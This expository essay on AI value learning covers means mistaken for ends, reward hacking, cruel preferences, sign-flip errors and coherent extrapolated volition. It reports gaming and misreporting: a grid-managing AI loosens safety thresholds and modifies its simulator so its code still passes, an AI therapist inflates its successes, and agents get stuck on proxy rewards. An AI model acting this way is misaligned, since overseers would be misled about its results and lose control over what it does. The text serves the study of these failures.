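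Averaging has the opposite fault. Suppose one of ten candidates is necessary, and the AI can increase the valuable variables by half each time it gives up a candidate. Giving up seven multiplies them by about 17 and leaves a 30% chance that the necessary one survives, so the expected value is about five times what it was. The AI would therefore accept a 70% chance of a worthless future. If giving up each candidate increased the variables by only 10%, the AI wouldn't give up any.

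Armstrong answers that any good argument for more caution can become part of the average. If people consider a 70% risk of losing everything unacceptable, the designer should give that loss a score below zero. This works for risks she understands well enough to score. A commenter described a case in which she might not. An opponent has hidden landmines along every route, in the places where they will do the most harm, and the driver can't predict where they are. It is then sensible to plan for the worst, because the opponent is trying to cause it. An AI searching for the highest score may likewise find the plans that exploit a designer's oversights, even though no opponent chose which human values she overlooked.

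## A means mistaken for an end

Armstrong thinks an AI loses little by keeping quirks, because it can satisfy them with little effort and get on with everything else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), by contrast, describes a world where keeping a false value leads the AI to produce the worst outcome available. The AI's goal includes the true value at full strength, but also gives a little credit to something that deserves none.

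An AI can mistake an instrumental goal, which a person wants only because it leads to something else, for something the person values in itself. Money is a familiar example. A woman who takes extra shifts to pay for a trip to see her sister chooses money over free time every week. An AI that recorded money as one of her values might keep finding her more shifts and never book the flight.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant sees the same choice whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case it should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

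### Why choices give credit to the means

People judge a situation partly by what they expect to come next. A chess player who cares only about winning will still prefer a position in which she has just captured the queen. But the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons ignores these expectations. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner assumes that

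probability of choosing clip A = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards within each clip.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses a point for each step. In clip A, the robot loses 1 point and ends at the left edge of a grid. In clip B, it loses 2 points but ends closer to the treasure. The formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, yet most people would choose B. The learner can account for this only by assigning some reward to the place where B ends. If a person wrongly believed that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, she would choose A, and the learner would assign reward to the left edge and so treat her factual mistake as part of what she values.

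Marklund and colleagues consider a learner that assumes people ignore future rewards when people actually take them into account. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, the data are unlimited, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward for each state is just that state's prospects (the reward people expect to follow from it) plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of true reward and prospects.

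Designers who write rewards by hand deliberately reward a means as if it were an end, because rewarding progress helps an AI learn faster. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues cite, an AI learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances and never arrived.

### Three states and two actions

Marklund and colleagues' example has three states. The AI spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. Each time it chooses to move from there, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, a slightly bad state worth −1 per step. Moving again takes it to the terminal goal, which is worth M, and from there it always returns to the common state. The AI can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal for as long as it chooses.

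People want the highest average reward per step, so the AI should always move. This gives an average of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average of −1.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the AI has a proxy that is correct except at the instrumental goal.

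| Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy average if the AI keeps moving | Proxy average if it stays there | True average of the policy it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.971 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.029 | 5 | −1 |

The AI switches when the credit exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 here, or less than 1% of the reward at the terminal goal. It still values the terminal goal at 100, but it can collect that reward only once every 102 steps and the credit at every step. Unlike the AI in the earlier examples of omission, which destroyed something it didn't count, this one values the terminal goal correctly but never pursues it.

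Their Theorem 1 concerns proxies that mix the true reward r with the prospects V of each state:

proxy = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. Rescaling the proxy or adding a constant changes nothing. The theorem takes any minimum degree of confusion, however small. If M is then large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1.

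In the numerical example, the true rewards of the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal are 0, −1 and 100. Their prospects, measured from the common state, are about 0, 97 and 99. The instrumental goal's prospect is so high because it is only one step from the terminal goal. If β is 2%, the instrumental goal's proxy reward is 0.96 and the AI behaves correctly. If β is 3%, the proxy reward rises to 1.94 and the AI stays at the instrumental goal for ever.

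The theorem shows that for any degree of confusion, however slight, there is a world in which it is fatal. It doesn't show that every slight confusion is fatal in a given world, and 2% does no harm in this one. But moderate numbers can be dangerous too. If the AI learns only prospects, it gets stuck whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is one half, that threshold is about 2.3.

### Which environments are vulnerable

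Marklund and colleagues name two features that make an environment vulnerable. Some states offer high reward, but the AI can't visit them often. Others have good prospects and the AI can visit them often, but they give much less reward than average. Their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they leave a general version for future work. They also expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and prospects, though they think expectations will strongly influence the learned rewards.

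*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a trained system. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An AI trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could keep collecting reward there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and the reward.

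The ladder case is less clear evidence that human foresight caused the error. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used a program that compared clips by the game's score. The clips lasted about 1.7 seconds, so a learner might also credit the ladder because it often appears just before points are scored. When people compared the clips, they were told to judge only the outcome they could see. Ibarz and colleagues also found that such failures persisted only when they stopped collecting new comparisons. If collection continues, an AI rewarded for standing on a ladder soon produces clips of itself doing so, and the people comparing them can judge those clips worse.

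Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer periods, until he no longer needs help. An AI that learned from comparisons of professional transcripts might count each short period of resistance as a success. Because a cured patient leaves, the AI would record more successes by asking for one-minute periods indefinitely. Each session could look like competent therapy, so this failure is harder to notice than an AI stuck on a ladder.

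The other example is an AI that people want to shut down. If it gets credit for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. The usual argument is instead that an AI would resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

A provider could fix the therapist once it noticed the problem. In their work on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues concede that designers can usually patch a failure once they find it, and that most known cases have been harmless. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to find in advance. In one of their examples, an AI that manages an energy grid gets credit for passing simulation tests, which are only a means of checking that the grid is safe. The AI loosens the safety thresholds that cause most outages and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

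### What makes a quirk cheaper than a means

The disaster in the three-state world happens only if the credit stays the same however long the AI collects it. Suppose instead that the instrumental goal gives 10 points for the first step of a visit, 5 for the second, 2.5 for the third and so on. Although the first step now earns about ten times the credit that trapped the AI before, the AI stays for only four steps, because a fifth would add less than it could earn by starting another round. The true average falls by about 6%, from 0.97 to 0.91.

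Diminishing returns protect the 1,005-variable model in the same way. Similarly, once a shop has accommodated the customer who doesn't want sweets between two and three, it has nothing more to gain from his quirk.

Limiting how often the AI can earn points for the instrumental goal also works. If the goal gave 10 points on arrival and nothing afterwards, the AI would move on at once and people would lose nothing. In Armstrong's account, the fear of terrorism is cheap to relieve because a fixed number of patrols is enough. If the AI believed that every extra patrol brought the same relief, it would have a reason to spend the whole budget on patrols.

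Finally, the AI can't be at the instrumental goal and the terminal goal at the same time. About half the harm would remain even if the instrumental goal were pleasant enough to be worth 0, because the AI would still give up an average of 0.98. A false value does much less harm if the AI can serve it alongside the real one. For example, the AI could play a woman's lucky song on the way to the airport without making her miss the flight.

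A fear of flying gets in the way of her visit, but giving the fear only a small weight can be enough to prevent that. One flight brings one visit, so an AI that gives the fear 5% as much weight as the visit will book the flight. The same weight on money would be more dangerous, because she could work a hundred shifts in the time one visit takes. A designer should therefore multiply the credit for a false item by the number of times the AI could collect it while pursuing the real goal once. In the three-state world, a credit of 1 point adds up to 102 points over a full round, slightly more than the 101 the proxy gives for completing the round.

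### How small a weight would have to be

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, work out when an added preference leaves an AI's best policy unchanged. They subtract a penalty from the reward for a task, with weight w and a size of at most C per step. If the AI discounts each future step by a factor γ, its performance on the original task falls by at most

wC / (1 − γ)

If each situation also has one best action, and it beats every alternative by more than this amount, the best policy stays the same.

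Suppose C is 1 and the best action always leads by at least 5 points. If γ is 0.99, any weight below 0.05 is safe. If γ is 0.999, the AI cares about a future roughly ten times as long, and the guarantee holds only for weights below 0.005. The guarantee is cautious, so a larger weight may also do no harm. But a designer can't use the guarantee without knowing the lead, and she is unlikely to know it if she is still working out what people value.

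A small weight can even help. In a game where an AI must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for distance from a target, with a weight of 0.01. After two million training steps, the AI succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90.5% without the penalty. They trained only three agents in each condition and did not test whether a simpler penalty would have worked as well.

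Weighting a doubtful item by its probability can still give it too much weight. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 5% chance that the instrumental goal is really an end worth 100 per step, and a 95% chance that it is worth −1. Its expected worth is about 4, so the AI goes there and stays. This is the better bet by the designer's own estimates, because the AI would collect 100 at every step if the unlikely possibility were true. But there is a 95% chance that people get the worst outcome. The AI would take the same gamble at any probability above about 2%. The rule for doubtful items gives the same threshold, so following it would not prevent the gamble.

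### Giving credit for progress safely

The shaping term from the first section gives an AI credit for reaching a means and takes the credit back when the AI leaves, so the AI doesn't get stuck there. In the three-state world, an AI that gained 10 points on reaching the instrumental goal would lose them on moving to the terminal goal. Staying would earn nothing extra, so always moving would remain the best policy. But the designer first has to know that the item is only a means. If Alice really enjoys vegetables, the assistant should count every meal.

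Marklund and Van Roy try to separate means from ends while the AI is learning. They score each clip by the rewards within it plus the person's estimate of the rewards that will follow, and the AI learns both parts from her choices. It can then attribute her preference for capturing a queen to the estimate and keep only winning in the reward. They prove that this method recovers the right reward even if the person is wrong about how the world works, provided her choices consistently follow from some belief about the future. Marklund and colleagues doubt that the separation will ever be perfect, and their theorem shows the danger of a small remaining confusion.

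Another approach is to correct the reward after seeing how the AI behaves. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue that many failures occur because people misjudge how small rewards add up. In their method, people compare the behaviour of an AI trained on a flawed reward with that of a safe reference policy, and the learner mainly lowers rewards that were too high. People compare whole trajectories instead of short segments, because a few seconds at the top of a ladder can look like progress even if the AI then stays there for ten minutes and achieves nothing. The method matched or beat every alternative tested on a set of tasks designed to provoke such failures.

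Van Roy (2025) recommends in *Reward Learning* that an AI keep learning about people's preferences while it acts. He suggests that the genie in the story of King Midas could have asked whether the king wanted even his food to turn to gold. Asking works well if someone can see that a means has replaced the end, but it works less well when that means is approval, because an AI that seeks approval as an end has a reason to make its behaviour look good to the people it asks.

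### Which biases are safe to keep

A designer can safely keep a bias if satisfying it soon stops earning the AI more credit, or if the AI can satisfy it without giving up what the person really wants. Many harmless quirks are like this. A bias is dangerous if the AI can keep earning credit for it instead of pursuing the real goal, and then even a weight of 1% may be too much. Money, approval, test results and signs of progress are likely to be dangerous in this way. They are also easy to mistake for values, because people pursue them consistently and for good reasons.

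Dropping everything that looks like a means would also be a mistake. Marklund and colleagues mention the idea that evolution gave people desires for food and play because these helped them pass on their genes. People now enjoy play for its own sake, and an AI that treated it as only a means would leave out something they value. Limiting the total credit for each doubtful item is safer than relying on a small weight, because the designer doesn't need to know which items are means. If play is a real value, people would still get some of it, though less than they would want if its worth to them kept growing.

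## Cruel preferences, and values with the wrong sign

Limiting how much credit an AI gets for satisfying a doubtful preference does little to protect people if satisfying it even once hurts someone. A man who wants his rival to suffer might be content with one broken leg, but the rival would still be injured. Cruelty, envy and spite are among the preferences that people most often want an AI to leave out, and even some people who would keep nearly all the others would exclude these.

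The rule for doubtful items works badly here because it counts keeping a preference as harmful only if the preference isn't real. If the man really wants his rival to suffer, p is 1 and the rule keeps the wish, no matter how much harm that does to the rival. Observing the man for longer wouldn't help, since nobody doubts that he has the wish.

In the forum discussion *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a retired man who writes science fiction raised a related worry about computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI learn people's preferences from their behaviour. People lie, steal and cheat, so he expected such an AI to learn bad things. One reply was that people usually do these things as a means to something else. An AI could recognise that a thief wants money, for example, and help him earn it. This is a good answer for theft, but it doesn't cover people who want to cause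 harm for its own sake. The writer still thought Russell's principles failed to deal with evil.

### Sadism, spite and punishment

Sadism, in a broad sense, is wanting there to be more suffering for its own sake, always or in certain circumstances. A sadist in this sense need not enjoy the suffering. Someone who wants an enemy to suffer because he deserves it would count, even if she would feel only that justice had been done. A kidnapper who hurts a hostage to get a ransom would not count if he would be just as happy to get the money without hurting anyone.

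Spite is the desire to frustrate other people's wishes, whether or not they suffer. A spiteful neighbour might cancel a man's gift to charity, knowing he would never find out. Spite can be useful, because people who will retaliate even when it harms them are harder to bully. A designer might therefore want to remove sadism without removing all spite.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes such preferences as a willingness to make others worse off, even if it also makes oneself worse off. Economists study them with money-burning games, in which players can destroy one another's money. Edge distinguishes them from altruistic punishment, which means punishing someone for violating a social norm. The broad definition of sadism makes no exception for such punishment, so a wish for retribution can be sadistic under that definition without being antisocial under Edge's.

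### A rule for adding up people's preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defines a person's utility by her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Using only informed preferences would remove some hostile ones. In one of his examples, a person resents someone he has just met because the newcomer's accent reminds him of a bad teacher, and he might stop if he realised why. But a person can know everything relevant about a rival and still want him to suffer.

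Harsanyi therefore needed a separate rule for the social utility function, which ranks outcomes for a whole society by combining its members' preferences. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he excludes clearly antisocial preferences from this function, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are fully informed. He argues that our moral commitments to other people come from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice.

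Giving cruel wishes a small weight would not be enough. Suppose a million people hate one man, and his suffering would give each of them 0.001 units of satisfaction but reduce his own by 500. Their gains add up to 1,000, so an AI that maximised total satisfaction would make him suffer.

In the later paper, Harsanyi goes further and excludes all external preferences from the social utility function. External preferences are usually understood as preferences about what happens to other people, so the rule would exclude kind wishes as well as cruel ones.

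### How counting malice rewards it

Armstrong's suggestion is narrower. He would remove only anti-altruistic preferences, and only when combining the utility functions of different people. In his research agenda, he says there are strong game-theoretical reasons for this but doesn't spell them out. One likely reason is that people could otherwise gain by being malicious.

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between Anna and Ben, and each person's welfare is the square root of what they receive. The AI maximises the sum of their utilities and may leave resources unused.

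| What they want | Anna's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Each cares only about their own welfare | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Ben also wants Anna's welfare to be low, half as strongly as he wants his own to be high | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| Each wants the other's welfare to be low, half as strongly | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Each wants the other's welfare to be low, one and a half times as strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Anna also wants Ben's welfare to be high, half as strongly as her own | 5.55 | 8.32 |

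Ben's malice gets him a larger share, so he has a reason to cultivate it or fake it. Anna can protect herself by becoming equally malicious. If both become malicious enough, the AI maximises the sum of their utilities by giving them nothing. Removing their hostile wishes would return each of them to 7.07.

The last row supports Harsanyi's broader rule. Anna's kindness leaves her worse off even by her own standard, which counts her own welfare plus half of Ben's. She scores 9.71, but would have scored 10.61 if the AI had ignored her kindness and divided everything equally. The AI already counts Ben's welfare once on his behalf, and her kindness makes it count half of that again.

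But the broader rule would omit real values if the sum left out some of those who matter. For instance, if the AI added up only living people's preferences, the rule would discard a woman's concern for animals or future generations. Armstrong's narrower rule would keep that concern. He leaves open whether the sum should cover only humanity or every being that can suffer.

### Why Armstrong makes this exception

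Armstrong would keep most quirks because satisfying them requires little sacrifice. But an AI can't satisfy someone who wants a real person to suffer unless that person does suffer.

His advice to keep doubtful preferences is also about describing one person accurately, so a cruel man's utility function would still include his cruelty. The advice doesn't address that cruelty if someone uses the function by itself, perhaps to build the man a personal assistant.

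*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists antisocial preferences among the known problems with aligning AI to what people prefer, and notes that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes aligning an assistant with the standards of its role instead of with its user's preferences. A good assistant might try to dissuade a user who wished harm on someone out of anger, and might refuse if he asked it to harm someone directly.

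An assistant like this could know about the man's hatred without helping him act on it, so its designer would not have to delete any preferences from its description of him. If it misjudged a request, it could still help the next time he explained himself, whereas a deleted preference might never be reconsidered.

Refusing to help someone is different from stopping him. Harsanyi writes that he has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but also no right to forcibly stop him from drinking. He makes exceptions for self-damaging behaviour that would do the person utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders. An assistant that refused to hurt the rival would still leave the man free to do it himself, so a designer would also have to decide whether the assistant should warn someone.

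### Retribution and envy

A filter that removes cruel preferences can also remove something people value. Suppose a woman wants her son's murderer to suffer in prison, and would want this even if it deterred nobody. She may know all the facts and still want it. Some people would call her wish justice and others would call it cruelty, so the filter's designers have to choose between these views.

If she wanted only to prevent other murders, the AI could look for a gentler way to do so. Counting the murderer's suffering as an end would then be the same mistake as counting money as an end, and the AI might keep punishing him long after the punishment had stopped protecting anyone. But she would support a long sentence whether she wanted him to suffer or only wanted to prevent other murders, so the AI couldn't learn her reason from her support alone.

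Envy is similar. A man earns 40 and learns that a colleague earns 60 for the same work. He says he would prefer them both to earn 40. He may resent her higher pay, or he may object to unequal pay for equal work. An AI that dismissed his preference as envy could be discarding a concern for fairness.

Suppose people have 100 wishes for someone else to be worse off. Sixty are malicious, and satisfying each would do 10 units of harm. The other 40 are claims of justice, and satisfying each would do 10 units of good. Satisfying all 100 would do 200 units of net harm, and dropping them all would have no effect. A filter that classified 80% of each kind correctly would let through 32 just claims and 12 malicious wishes, for a net gain of 200 units. At 60% accuracy it would let through 24 of each, which is no better than dropping everything. A designer should therefore try to separate the two kinds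 only if she can do it fairly reliably, and she has no neutral way to measure reliability here because people disagree about which wishes are just.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the people affected by an AI system negotiate its standards. It warns against simply following the majority, because an AI trained on the judgements of people who don't notice a kind of discrimination will almost certainly cause harm. One alternative is to give more weight to the people the harm would affect most directly. This helps more with prejudice, where the victims know things that others overlook, than with retribution, where both the grieving mother and the prisoner have a strong claim to be heard.

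If the parties can't agree, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using standards they would hypothetically accept. It argues that disagreement often does little damage, because people can use separate AI systems. But it concedes that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, as a system that helped punish people would.

### Meeting hostile urges harmlessly

Another way to handle hostile wishes may be to give them an outlet, as Armstrong's murderous altruist does by playing aggressive online games. Armstrong also mentions BDSM communities, which balance desires for risk and safety. Such outlets are a good compromise when someone wants the excitement of a fight or the feeling of power, because other people can agree to take part.

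It works less well if he wants a particular person to suffer. Harsanyi argues that people want real achievements, love and respect, and would not be satisfied by even a perfect illusion of them. The same should often be true of revenge. Beating a character who looks like his rival would not give the man what he wants, and convincing him that the character was his rival would mean deceiving him.

An AI might also not choose the game. Suppose hurting the rival would score 10 for satisfying the man's hostility and lose 3 for going against his kindness, a total of 7, while the game would score 6. An AI that served only the man would hurt the rival. If it also counted the rival's loss of 20, hurting him would score −13 and the game would be better. The compromise therefore depends on the AI counting the rival's interests, unless the man is kind enough to reject the harm himself.

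If the AI deleted his hostility completely, it would have no reason to offer the game. He would lose 6 units of harmless satisfaction, and nobody would gain. A better filter would remove only the AI's reason to hurt real people and keep whatever part of the wish a game could satisfy.

### When cruelty could matter on a large scale

It seems unlikely that anyone would deliberately cause suffering on an astronomical scale, because that would take both the wish and the power, and most sadists can hurt only a few people. The risk would be greater if ideas that encourage sadism spread, if training gave AI systems sadistic preferences, if more people grew up with such preferences, or if institutions failed to keep sadists from gaining power. A powerful AI that faithfully served a cruel person would give them much of the power they lacked.

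Trying to reduce sadism could also backfire. Publicising the dangers of sadism might spread sadistic ideas, and a measure that removed useful spite along with sadism might leave decent people easier to exploit. These risks are reasons to test such measures carefully, but they are weaker reasons against removing cruel wishes from an AI's goal, because designers could do that without publicising anything new about sadism.

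### When an error reverses the goal

A cruel preference gives negative value to someone else's welfare. Even if a designer removed every such preference, a fault could reverse the sign of a good one, so that the AI minimises what it should maximise. Unlike the sign flip in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, this can happen to an AI that has learned a person's values correctly.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that it is dangerous to give an AI a full description of human values. If an AI contains people's exact value function V, a small change could make it maximise −V. It would then seek the outcome people would hate most, which might be endless torture. If the AI were designed badly enough, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit of memory could cause this change. Yudkowsky calls an AI outcome hyperexistential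 if it is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

A full description could also be dangerous even without any fault. Someone trying to extort the AI could threaten to bring about whatever V ranks lowest. The AI would try hardest to avoid that outcome, so it would be the most effective threat, and perhaps more likely to happen as a result.

Yudkowsky suggests that people who label outcomes for an early AI could give the same label to every outcome as bad as death or worse. The figures below illustrate the effect.

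| Outcome | Full description | Full description, reversed | Single label | Single label, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Endless torture | −10,000 | 10,000 | −100 | 100 |

The reversed AI chooses torture if it has a full description, but is indifferent between torture and death if it has a single label. In the second case it would probably choose whichever was easier, and killing people is likely to be easier than keeping them alive to suffer.

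The single label can lead the AI to choose badly even when its values aren't reversed. Suppose the AI has to choose between a plan with a 2% risk of killing everyone and a plan with a 1% risk of endless torture, and either plan otherwise leads to a good future. The plans are worth 96 and −1 under the full description, but 96 and 98 under the single label, so an AI with the single label chooses the plan that risks torture. If the AI were sure to face this choice, and the single label would make a reversed AI kill people instead of torturing them, the single label would be better only if the chance of a reversal were above about 1%.

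Sign errors complicate the advice to keep doubtful preferences, because the values that are most dangerous to omit, such as avoiding pain, also do the most harm when reversed. Reversing the sign of the exponential penalty for suffering in Armstrong's 2021 formula would turn it into an exponentially growing reward.

### Ways to make a reversal less harmful

Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, W, to the goal. W would give an even lower score to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. A reversed AI would then cover the universe with this paper instead of torturing people, and an extortionist would threaten to make the paper. But while the AI was working correctly, it would notice that the paper was likely to appear only because W was in its goal. It could make the paper less likely by leaving W out of its successor's goal, which would remove the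 protection.

A better decoy might be a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. W would need enough weight for the AI to make a small effort to prevent the event, but not so much that the AI neglected people.

Yudkowsky prefers an early AI that does limited tasks and does not try to learn all human values, least of all the parts that identify fates worse than death. Reversing its goal would not point it towards torture, because it would lack the information to work out what people hate most. It would avoid affecting anything its operators had not approved. Its safety would depend on a general way to avoid side effects, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect to be hard to build reliably.

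He accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Designers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other, just as nobody worries that a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is similar to one that gives −34. But he thinks that far fewer goals lead to fates worse than death, since most simple goals would merely kill everyone, and that designers should therefore stay well away from such fates.

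Many sign errors would not lead to torture. If a website sorted its comments in reverse order, the worst-rated ones would come first. But if it reversed only the effect of each upvote, comments with no votes could come first, which is odd but not the worst possible order. Similarly, reversing an AI's reward for exploring might only stop it from learning.

When OpenAI researchers were training the language model GPT-2 on people's ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That reversal alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty that affected how natural the text was, so the model kept writing fluently. Because the researchers had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only that. A sign error can therefore leave a system competent but make it produce what people rated worst. The model could only write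 text, though, so the incident provides little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

Armstrong has suggested a way to make a complete reversal of an AI's goal harmless. The designer gives outcomes a score U between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by X, a trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1. A correct AI sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. A reversed AI tries to minimise the product, so it sets X to −1 and also makes U as high as possible, which gives people the same good world. But this doesn't help if the error is inside U and reverses only the part about suffering, because both AIs would then aim for more suffering.

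Ordinary engineering could catch some of these errors. Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit, though it would not fix a programmer's mistake in the code. The GPT-2 bug ran until training finished because the researchers were asleep. They later suggested that anyone rating the text should be able to stop the training, as Toyota's workers can stop the production line when they see a fault.

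## Keeping only what people would endorse on reflection

Someone has to decide whether a grieving mother's wish for punishment is justice or cruelty. A designer who doesn't trust her own judgement could leave the decision to the mother, or to the mother's extrapolated volition, which is what she would conclude if she knew all the facts and had time to think. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring him that, because you expect he would ask for it if he knew there was no orange juice.

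Keeping only the preferences people would endorse on reflection is meant to avoid including too many or too few. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) objects to giving an AI a short list of moral principles because people have hundreds of drives, and a list of ten would leave out the rest. The AI might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty. An AI that served every drive, however, would also serve hatreds that people wish they didn't have. If reflection worked as intended, it would remove the hatreds and keep the love of liberty without the designer having to list either.

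### Three kinds of reflection

Arbital's article describes three ways to extrapolate what someone wants. The AI can imagine the person with more knowledge, with more time to consider arguments, or with better self-understanding and perhaps more self-control. The lemonade example needs only more knowledge. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Someone who campaigns to ban green shoes, believing he does it out of kindness, might stop if he could see how bitter he feels towards the people who wear them.

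In Yudkowsky's example of self-knowledge, a man called Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

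The AI uses Fred's meta-preference as a filter, checking whether he wants a desire to count before working out what he wants overall. Unlike Harsanyi's rule against malice, this filter needs no list of forbidden preferences, but it excludes malicious preferences only when the people who have them disapprove of them.

The AI also needs a rule about which changes of mind to accept. Some things that would change a person's mind, such as a rotating spiral pattern that disrupted her brain, aren't arguments. Arbital proposes using the conditions people would themselves endorse for telling valid arguments from those that merely change their minds. Self-control raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide which parts of a person should control the others. A widower might consider his grief a weakness and wish it gone. If the AI let that wish override his other feelings, it could delete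 his attachment to his wife.

### Where people's wishes diverge

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for an AI that acts for everyone. The AI would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where our wishes agreed. He includes growing up together because people's values depend partly on other people, and someone who reflected alone might end up with different values.

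He uses three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, need a long education before one at a medium distance seemed obvious, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

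Agreement in this scheme depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. For example, if each person in the smaller group cared eight times as much, the totals would be 80 and 60.

Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. It should also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely.

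This would protect many values that only some people hold. The AI might never promote a minority's way of life, but it could stop others from wiping it out. The same protection might let a prejudiced minority block a reform if its prejudice survived reflection.

Within two days, Yudkowsky no longer considered these rules a necessary part of CEV. He meant CEV to be a starting point from which people could choose a better system, and he worried that too much compromise would leave them stuck with the programmers' first attempt. A later statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the AI act only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

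Agreement among most people doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be kind. The others might vote to let anyone with enough computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. This rule wouldn't harm the people who voted for it. He called this a real possibility but refused to prevent it with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

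Bargaining can also produce bad outcomes. Suppose that people's representatives negotiate over the future, and that a randomly chosen person decides everything if the talks fail. Let a good future be worth 1 and an empty universe 0. If 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the expected value of failed talks for everyone else is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. They would prefer an empty universe to that risk, so the 1% could demand almost everything.

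Yudkowsky suggests a Last Judge as a possible safeguard. This is a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. To show the risk, he imagines someone from the America of 1800 judging the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from the present could stop a terrible future, but could also reject a good one because it shocked him.

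### Making present mistakes permanent

The best argument for reflection is that people have been badly wrong about morality before. In Arbital's example, the Ancient Greeks ask a superintelligence to promote personal virtues such as a glorious death in battle. An AI that kept all their doubtful preferences would continue to arrange such deaths long after their descendants would have stopped valuing them.

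Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and Yudkowsky suspects that some current practice will look as bad to future generations. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If he is right about any of them, an AI that learned today's values accurately would learn the mistake too.

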